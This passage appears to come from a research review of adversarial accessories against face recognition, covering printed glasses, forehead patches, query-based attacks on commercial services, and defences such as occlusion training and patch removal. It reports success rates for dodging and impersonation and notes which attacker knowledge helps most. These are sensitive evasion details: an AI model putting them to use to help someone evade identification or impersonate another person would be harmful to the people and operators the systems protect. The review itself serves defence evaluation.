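These rates are for verification. Xiao and colleagues also tested identification, in which the recogniser picks the nearest face from a gallery of 400 people. On CosFace, GenAP's dodging rate rose from 61% to 71%, because dodging succeeds if any of the other 399 people is a closer match than the wearer. Its impersonation rate fell from 58% to 34%, because the target has to be the closest match in the whole gallery.

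### Testing the explanation with cars

Xiao and colleagues think GenAP's patterns transfer because they resemble faces. To test this, they repeated the impersonation attack with a StyleGAN2 trained on cars and an untrained one with random weights.

| Generator trained on | ArcFace (white-box) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.75% |
| Nothing | 26.25% | 1% | 1% |

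The car generator's patterns transferred much worse than even those made by direct optimisation, which uses no generator. So restricting the search is not enough to prevent overfitting, and restricting it to the wrong kind of image makes transfer worse.

The results from two latent spaces also suggest that a narrower search does not by itself improve transfer. Of the attacks from the latent space W+, 57.5% worked on CosFace, compared with 47.75% from the much smaller W.

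The test covers only impersonation, so it doesn't show whether face-like patterns transfer well in general or help only by resembling the target. A face generator can draw something close to the target's own eyes and brows, and pasting those in already works on CosFace in 37% of cases. A car generator can't do this, which may be why it fails. Repeating the comparison for dodging, where there is no target to resemble, would separate the two explanations.

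### One wearer and three targets

GenAP's physical test was very small. One volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames computed on ArcFace for three targets, and Xiao and colleagues took 100 still images from a frontal video for each target. They then measured the average cosine similarity between these images and the target on the two other recognisers.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
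| CosFace, direct | 0.168 | 0.182 | 0.041 |
| CosFace, GenAP | 0.272 | 0.214 | 0.120 |
| FaceNet, direct | 0.233 | −0.039 | 0.322 |
| FaceNet, GenAP | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.334 |

The version of GenAP in this test was ahead in five of the six comparisons, although two of the FaceNet differences are tiny. GenAP's high success rates all come from digital tests. For the printed frames, the paper reports neither success rates nor thresholds to compare the similarities with, so it is unclear whether either recogniser would have accepted the volunteer as any of the three targets.

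### Attacks that only query the system

An attacker without a substitute model can send images to the recogniser and learn from the results. Sharif and colleagues tried this in 2016 on Face++, where they had enrolled ten people. For each image, the service returned the three most probable names with confidence scores. Their program drew varied glasses onto a photograph and gradually changed them to move the target's name up the list.

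The researchers attempted four impersonations three times each, and every attempt succeeded. Each impersonation took between 25 and 134 queries on average. The program tried 25 designs per round, so the easiest impersonation took only one round. For two of the pairs, the researchers deliberately chose a target who was not among the first three names. But with ten people enrolled, three names cover nearly a third of the list. In a gallery of thousands, they would give the program much less information. The researchers didn't print these glasses.

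They did not pursue dodging, because glasses in random colours had worked immediately for several images. This result came from a ten-person system in 2016, but it suggests the system had trouble with bold glasses of any kind.

GaP, the grey forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues presented in 2025, comes from the same kind of search. The program tries about 32 blobs per round on ArcFace and needs 10,000 to 20,000 similarity scores in all. The researchers then tested the finished patch on FaceNet and SphereFace, which the search had not used. The table shows how often each patch prevented a match in digital tests on LFW.

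| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The 86.4% on FaceNet overstates how well the patterns transfer, because an unoptimised piece of another person's forehead achieved 68.2%. Optimisation added 18 points there, compared with 75 on ArcFace. The test also covered only transfer from ArcFace to FaceNet, which was the easier direction for GenAP too.

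Instead of using a generator, GaP restricts the patch by requiring it to be grey and symmetrical. When the researchers allowed colour, the success rate fell from 80.7% to 70.1% on ArcFace and from 86.4% to 58.2% on FaceNet. Dropping the symmetry rule instead lowered the two rates to 65.4% and 68.5%. Like the generator in GenAP, these restrictions improved transfer, but they took no work to build.

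Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Nobody wore a plain patch for comparison, which matters most for FaceNet. Kaznacheev and colleagues call the patch universal, but their published algorithm computes it from two photographs of one person, and they report no separate test on people outside the search. They acknowledge that people would probably notice the patch.

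According to commercial services' own figures, their query limits in 2025 would stretch an attack of this size over minutes or hours but not prevent it. A finished product may be a harder target, since a door that only opens or stays shut reveals much less per attempt than a similarity score.

### Commercial systems from 2016 to 2026

ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet are research models that anyone can download. A commercial interface is a service that compares images sent by customers. A complete product, such as a phone or an entrance gate, adds its own camera, thresholds and checks that a live person is present. A pattern that works on a research model may fail on a commercial interface, and even one that works on an interface may fail on a complete product.

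The best-known test on products is of AT3D, the 3D-printed face covering. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it misled recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, two popular phones and two access-control systems. The search starts from the target's own face. The wearer glues on the printed piece, which has depth that flat paper lacks, so these results are poor evidence about eyeglass frames.

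Yang and colleagues argue that most earlier physical attacks are either easy to detect or ineffective against commercial systems. They compare seven of these attacks and say only two were tested on commercial recognition systems. One is adversarial eyeglass frames, but the 2016 test of glasses on Face++ was purely digital.

In their 2026 test on a commercial camera, Leonenkova and colleagues also displayed patches from three earlier methods on the phone. The earlier patches prevented recognition in 24% to 28% of trials, compared with 56% for the team's best patch. *Adversarial Mask* reached 28%, far below its result in the corridor test, where 29 of 30 people went unidentified. That test was white-box, however, and a mask covers more of the face than a phone screen. A blank screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising people, so the patches themselves had an effect.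 The volunteers were all enrolled users trying to avoid recognition, and the study did not test impersonation.

The table sets out the tests on commercial systems by year of publication.

| Year | System | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Face++ interface, ten people enrolled | Digital glasses found by querying (Sharif and colleagues) | All four impersonations succeeded |
| 2021 | Face++ and Aliyun interfaces | Digital GenAP glasses computed on ArcFace (Xiao and colleagues) | Dodging 80% and 99%, impersonation 34% and 17% |
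| 2023 | Three interfaces, two phones, two access-control systems | 3D-printed pieces glued to the face (Yang and colleagues) | Attacks succeeded on all three kinds of system |
| 2025 | Three interfaces | Digital SAP-DIFF face masks computed on FaceNet | Impersonation 0% to 6% |
| 2026 | Face++ interface | Patches on a phone screen (Leonenkova and colleagues) | Similarity 0.755 to 0.804, no success rate |
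| 2026 | One commercial camera | The same patches | Dodging 24% to 56% |

No one wore printed eyeglass frames in front of a commercial system in any of these tests. The results for glasses are digital, while the physical successes come from 3D-printed pieces and a phone screen. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe a similar gap for adversarial make-up, which has proved hard to transfer to real-world conditions. The newest result for glasses dates from 2021, and a provider can replace the model behind an interface at any time, so the Face++ of 2016, 2021 and 2026 may be three different recognisers.

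The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. For the research models, Xiao and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on 6,000 pairs of photographs. Only 3,000 of those pairs showed two different people, which is far too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million, the setting in the police mugshot test. At a setting that strict, GenAP would probably succeed much less often at impersonation and more often at dodging. The results for Aliyun look like those of a strict system, with success rates of 99% for dodging and 17% for impersonation. Wei and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the field lacks standard benchmarks for physical attacks and studies of how these attacks carry over to other systems when thresholds change.

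For systems in use in 2026, the evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about dodging than impersonation. Dodging transferred better in most of GenAP's tests, worked on a commercial camera in 2026, and gets easier as operators tighten their thresholds. However, these studies are not enough to estimate a success rate for printed glasses. An operator could measure one by having volunteers wear printed glasses computed on several public recognisers, at the threshold the system uses, with ordinary patterned frames as the control.

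## Can recognisers be made to resist adversarial accessories?

It is also useful to test a defence on ordinary glasses, because a recogniser that fails on them is easier to evade. In Sharif and colleagues' 2019 work, the VGG networks had error rates on ordinary glasses of 7.81% for the ten-person network and 26.87% for the 143-person network. Retraining on faces with such glasses added reduced the rate to no more than 4.60% for either network. The researchers suspected that some people's original training photographs never showed them in glasses. The same retraining did not work on the OpenFace networks until the researchers added another layer to the classifier.

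### Average glasses and the worst glasses

Training with ordinary glasses lowers the recogniser's average error over such designs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,g}\bigl[L(f_\theta(x+g),\, y)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the recogniser's weights, $x$ is a photograph of person $y$, $g$ is a randomly chosen pair of ordinary glasses, and the loss $L$ is high when the recogniser gives the wrong answer. An attacker instead searches for the pattern with the highest loss, which can be very high even when the average loss is low. In digital tests on these retrained networks, AGNs and the 2016 method both dodged recognition in every attempt.

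The remaining 4.60% also matters if the attacker can choose which glasses to wear. If the failures were spread evenly, someone who tried 48 ordinary designs, as many as Sharif and colleagues took from each AGN, would have about a 90% chance of finding one that works. The failures probably cluster on a few people instead, who could then dodge recognition without any adversarial pattern. Training with ordinary glasses is still worthwhile because it removes accidental errors, but it does not defend against optimised patterns.

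### A detector with a perfect score

Sharif and colleagues also trained a second network to detect attacks, using a design by Jan Hendrik Metzen and co-workers that had done well in earlier comparisons. The detector takes its input from a middle layer of the VGG network and classifies the image as ordinary or adversarial. Its training set contained 20 photographs of each of 170 people and an adversarial version of every photograph. On 20 other people, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

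The researchers then trained AGNs to make glasses that fooled both the recogniser and the detector. Dodging succeeded in 100% of attempts on both VGG recognisers. Impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the ten-person recogniser and 90% on the 143-person one, compared with 88% without the detector. The glasses looked less real, but the detector did not otherwise hinder the attack.

The detector scored perfectly only against attacks that were not designed to evade it. An evaluator should therefore attack the recogniser and the detector together, and treat results from attacks on the recogniser alone as an upper limit on how well the defence works. These tests were digital, and the detector raised an alarm only when it estimated the probability of an attack to be at least 0.5. A lower threshold might have caught some of the glasses, but with more false alarms.

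### Why defences against faint changes fail on frames

Adversarial training replaces the average over ordinary examples with the worst case the defender can find:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the standard version, the change $\delta$ may cover the whole image, but no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, for example 8 levels out of 255. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this against the 2016 eyeglass attack on a VGG network that recognised ten people. Under strong attacks, even the best version identified fewer than 40% of faces correctly. On unaltered photographs, it identified fewer than 70% correctly, compared with 98.94% for the undefended network. Randomised smoothing, which adds random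 noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, identified fewer than 20% correctly even under fairly weak attacks.

Both defences work much better against the attacks they were designed for. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 levels, the undefended network had 0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 73.62%.

Eyeglass frames change few pixels, but by a large amount. A frame covers 6.5% of the image, and its colours can easily differ from the original by 128 levels, 16 times the limit of 8. The total change is also larger. Changing all 150,528 colour values by 8 levels gives a Euclidean distance of about 3,100, while changing the frame's roughly 9,800 values by 128 gives about 12,700. This is a problem because the training makes the recogniser stable close to each photograph, and the frames take the image well outside that region.

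### Training against occlusions

Wu and colleagues kept adversarial training but replaced the faint change with a rectangle that covers part of the face. For each training photograph, the program does the following:

1. It places a grey rectangle on the photograph and measures the recogniser's loss.
2. It moves the rectangle in steps of five pixels and keeps the position with the highest loss.
3. It leaves the rectangle there and adjusts the colours inside it 30 or 50 times, each time to raise the loss further.
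4. It trains the recogniser to give the correct name for the resulting image.

The rectangle measures 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the image. Its colours start at mid-grey and can move by half the full range, so they can reach any value. A 100 by 50 rectangle has nearly 900 possible positions, so testing them all is slow. A faster version uses the gradient to choose 30 promising positions and tests only those, with slightly worse results. The defender doesn't need to know whom an attacker wants to impersonate, because the training penalises any wrong answer.

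The paper reports accuracy under the eyeglass-frame attack only as curves, which are far above those of the two older defences. It gives exact figures for a square patch placed at random on the face and computed to make the recogniser name a chosen person. The table shows how often the recogniser still named the right person as the patch grew.

| Defence | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
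|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Training on faint changes | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 33.80% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| Occlusion training, 100 × 50 | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
| Occlusion training, 70 × 70 | 99.41% | 98.37% | 97.29% | 96.53% | 63.23% | 44.14% |

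Occlusion training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and it worked against patches up to 50% larger than the training rectangle. Against the smallest patches, the two older defences did worse than no defence. Wu and colleagues also report good results for other shapes, including a heart that covers 8% of the face. But occlusion training fails when the patch covers a quarter of the image, and it does not protect against faint changes to the whole image. With changes of 4 levels per pixel, accuracy was about 1% with or without the training.

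All these tests were digital. Wu and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on resistance to real objects, since a printed pattern must also work from different viewpoints. That inference is reasonable for accessories of the same size and shape.

### FACESEC: one defence, five recognisers

Two of the three researchers later tested occlusion training more widely. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, describe every attack by four properties, so that an evaluator can vary one and hold the others fixed:

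- **Pattern:** faint changes to the whole image, eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask with a coarse grid of colours that could be printed on cloth.
- **Knowledge:** nothing about the recogniser, its training photographs, its architecture, or both.
- **Goal:** dodging or impersonation.
- **Reach:** a separate pattern for each photograph, or one pattern for several.

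The next table shows how often eyeglass frames let their wearers dodge five undefended recognisers, each with 100 people on its list. An attacker without full knowledge of a recogniser computed the frames on a substitute.

| Recogniser | No knowledge | Training photographs | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
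| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Knowing the architecture helped the attacker far more than knowing the training photographs. This may be partly because the researchers built each recogniser by adding a final layer to a public network. If the attacker's substitute started from the same network, it shared many of the target's original weights as well as its design. Many developers build recognisers this way, and naming the network they started from may give an attacker most of the necessary information. Impersonation was much harder, and the frames succeeded in at most 2% of attempts with no knowledge of the recogniser, compared with 58% to 99% with full knowledge.

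Tong and colleagues then retrained all five recognisers with occlusion training. VGGFace, which had failed on nearly every pair of adversarial frames, now identified more than 70% of wearers correctly, and it did similarly well against stickers. But on four of the five recognisers, face masks still let wearers dodge recognition in more than 70% of attempts. On the fifth, FaceNet, the success rate of masks fell from 100% to 24%, but the defence helped much less against frames and stickers.

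The mask's size may explain the result for VGGFace. Before the program fits it to the face, the mask measures 160 by 80 pixels, or about 26% of the image, and occlusion training had already failed against square patches covering 25%. The stickers cover about 20%, a size at which the training still worked fairly well. But size doesn't explain the FaceNet result, so a developer can't assume that a result on one network will hold on another.

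A later test supports that caution. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, applied occlusion training to MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones, and had it identify people from a list of 100. It identified only 3.15% of people in adversarial glasses. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was also low, at 80.07%, whereas Wu and colleagues had found no such loss. The training may not have suited this network, or the researchers may not have found good settings for it.

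### Would a generator help the defender?

Sharif and colleagues proposed using AGN designs as varied training examples, but neither they nor the later defence studies discussed here measured whether this makes a recogniser more resistant.

A recogniser that resists every AGN design may still fail on the pink and green blotches made by direct optimisation, because the generator can produce only some of the possible patterns.

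The main advantage of a generator would be speed. Once trained, it draws a new design in one pass, whereas occlusion training adjusts the colours 30 or 50 times for every photograph. However, the designs work against the recogniser as it was when the generator was trained. As the recogniser learns to resist them, the developer would have to keep updating the generator, which would reduce the time saved.

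Liu and colleagues found that training on patches of varied shape, which requires no neural generator, helped somewhat. They trained a network to find adversarial patches, using either rectangles or irregular blobs made by filtering random noise. Accuracy on faces with adversarial glasses was 78.55% with a version trained on rectangles and more than 91% with versions trained on blobs. An AGN varies colour and texture instead. To measure how much this helps, a developer could train one recogniser on AGN glasses and another on directly optimised ones, with the same computing time, and attack each with both kinds.

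### Finding the pattern and covering it

Wu and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector does not settle what to do with a suspicious image. Keeping a door locked stops an impersonator, but a dodger in front of a shop's camera remains unidentified even if the detector raises an alarm. Patch removal is meant to identify the person by finding the adversarial pattern, covering it and running recognition on the rest of the face.

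Covering an accessory only works if the recogniser can still identify a face with part of it hidden. Liu and colleagues covered the glasses using their exact position, to rule out detection errors. A recogniser with ordinary training then identified 64.23% of people. One trained on photographs with irregular holes identified 91.42%, less than three percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

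RADAP uses a second neural network to mark the pixels it classifies as part of an adversarial pattern. An attacker who knows about this network can design a pattern to deceive it too. RADAP therefore divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and covers a whole cell if the network marks more than about 7% of it. To keep a cell from being covered, the attacker has to hide nearly all of the pattern in that cell from the network.

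The table gives accuracy on MobileFaceNet against glasses designed for dodging.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion training | 80.07% | 3.15% | 3.15% |
| JPEG compression | 88.57% | 29.96% | 1.33% |
| Smoothing of sharp detail | 87.59% | 47.26% | 18.09% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 5.18% | 5.18% |
| Segment and Complete | 92.97% | 30.76% | 14.42% |
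| RADAP without the grid | 94.00% | 91.39% | 16.45% |
| RADAP with the grid | 94.01% | 84.72% | 82.85% |

Without the grid, RADAP was nearly as accurate as it would be with perfect patch detection, but its accuracy fell to 16.45% when the attacker took the defence into account. The detector in the 2019 study had also failed under that kind of attack. With the grid, RADAP's accuracy hardly changed. This is the best result here for a defence against glasses, though a stronger attack may exist. Liu and colleagues describe how their attack deals with the patch-finding network, but not the grid.

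They also tested RADAP on five recognisers that compare pairs of faces, without retraining the patch finder. At a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, these recognisers still accepted 73% to 98% of same-person pairs in which one face wore adversarial glasses. The test against an informed attacker covered only the MobileFaceNet classifier.

Unlike real glasses, the ones in these tests were tinted skin in the shape of a frame, because the attack started from the wearer's face and could change each colour value by at most 30% of its range. Opaque frames with a tortoiseshell pattern might look quite different to a patch finder trained on such images. One of the attacks, TAP, comes from Xiao and colleagues' paper on GenAP, but it appears to be their strong version of direct optimisation, not the search within a face generator.

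An operator could avoid the problem by covering all glasses, because a realistic design helps an attacker only if the system has to tell adversarial frames from ordinary ones. Judging by the 91.42%, the loss of accuracy could be small on a list of 100 people, though it would probably be larger at a strict threshold. Covering glasses would not stop an attack that uses a hat sticker or a forehead patch.

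Newer methods repair the image instead of leaving a hole. *IAP* describes two that use diffusion models. DIFFender uses text to help locate the patch and then restores the area beneath it, while DiffPAD increases the image's resolution and fills in the missing region. According to the same overview, recent defences concentrate on regions that strongly influence the network's answer. This could work poorly against glasses, since the area around the eyes is likely to influence a face recogniser in any photograph. Wei and colleagues note that a denoising program may neutralise a physical patch by treating it as noise. Such a program should be less likely to remove a pattern that resembles an ordinary pair of frames.

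### Guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the answer for a given image. PatchCleanser does this by covering the image with masks in many positions, chosen so that at least one of them hides the entire patch. It compares the recogniser's answers and uses a second round of masks to settle disagreements. If the recogniser gives the right name for every pair of masks, no patch small enough to fit under one mask can change the result, regardless of how realistic the patch is or how the attacker found it.

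Glasses are an awkward shape for this method because they are thin but wide. The AGN's pictures of frames measure 64 by 176 pixels, which is 22% of a 224 by 224 image, although the frames themselves cover only about 6.5% of it. A mask large enough to hide the glasses would also hide the eyes and eyebrows.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, PatchCleanser kept 63.21% accuracy against stickers but only 5.18% against glasses. This failure doesn't contradict PatchCleanser's proof, which covers only patches small enough for the mask. RADAP worked on glasses, but its developers acknowledge that its robustness would be difficult to prove because it relies on a neural network to find the patch.

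### More views, depth and signs of life

A printed pattern has to work from every angle the camera records. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) exploit this by moving the camera. (This is a different Wu from the one who proposed occlusion training.) One network updates its estimate of who the person is after each view, and another chooses where the camera should go next. The team trained both networks on patches that were not tied to a particular attack, and report that the average success rate of unfamiliar attacks fell by 95%.

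Extra views should help more against impersonation than against dodging. In the 2019 printed tests, the AGN glasses succeeded at dodging in 97% of frames and at impersonation in 68%, once the researchers had settled on a target. If a door opened only when five views all matched the target, impersonation would succeed $0.68^5$, or about 15%, of the time. If a surveillance system needed one correct match in five, dodging would still succeed $0.97^5$, or about 86%, of the time. Both figures assume that the views are independent, but frames of the same person in the same glasses are correlated.

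Liveness checks test whether the camera is recording a real person rather than a photograph, a screen or a mask. Such deceptions are called presentation attacks, and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) counts adversarial glasses among the objects used for them. But someone in printed glasses is alive, moves naturally and has a face with real depth, so a check designed to catch flat photographs would be unlikely to reject the wearer.

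Depth can also help if the system uses it to identify the person. Printed colours do not change the shape of a face, so a recogniser that compares shapes should be harder to fool with them. An infrared camera alone is not enough, because Cohen and Sharif have computed a wearable pattern for near-infrared recognisers.

Recent results give little reason to rely on liveness checks alone. Borsukiewicz and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the 3D-printed face pieces of AT3D can evade both recognisers and anti-spoofing defences. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion, to place a reflected image between the face and the camera. The attack fooled five open-source recognisers and evaded three presentation-attack detectors. Neither result involves eyeglass frames, and these studies did not measure how often a liveness check would reject printed ones.

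### Which defences have faced realistic glasses?

The next table compares how researchers tested the main defences. It includes *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which tests its defence against digital versions of Komkov and Petiushko's hat stickers and against an attack adapted to the defence.

| Defence | Attacker took it into account | Realistic generated glasses | Printed and worn |
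|---|---|---|---|
| Training with ordinary glasses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack detector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion training | Yes | No | No |
| RADAP | Yes | No | No |
| PatchCleanser | Yes | No | No |
| Artificial immune system | Yes | No | No |

Only the first two defences were tested against AGN designs, and both failed. The others might do better. Occlusion training is the most promising in principle, because its rectangle can take any colours, including those of ordinary frames. RADAP's prospects are less certain because its patch finder was trained on one kind of attack, although it also did well against three others.

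*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) concludes that existing defences give some protection against specific attacks but remain vulnerable to others. The results for glasses agree with this. A developer can choose a defence that works against a known accessory on a known network, but has little basis for predicting how well it will work against a new accessory.

### A test with unseen shapes and patterns

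To show that a recogniser resists accessories in general, its developers would have to finalise the whole system and then hand it to a separate team that knows how the defence works. That team would attack it with four accessory shapes not used in building the defence, such as glasses, hat stickers, forehead patches and face masks. For each shape, it would compute patterns by direct optimisation, with an AGN and by latent search, increasing the computing time until the attacks' success rate stopped rising.

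The team should judge the defence by its worst result across the 12 kinds of attack. A defence that stops 95% of attacks of eleven kinds and none of the twelfth has an average of 87%, but an informed attacker would use the twelfth. The team should also repeat the attacks on the same recogniser without the defence. If they fail there too, they are too weak to test the defence. A second control would use ordinary patterned accessories of the same shapes to measure how often the defence rejects or misidentifies innocent wearers.

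The developers would then print the most successful patterns. If none of 59 wearers fools the system, they can be 95% confident that the success rate for people like them is below 5%. With three wearers, as in the 2016 and 2019 studies, the same result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.
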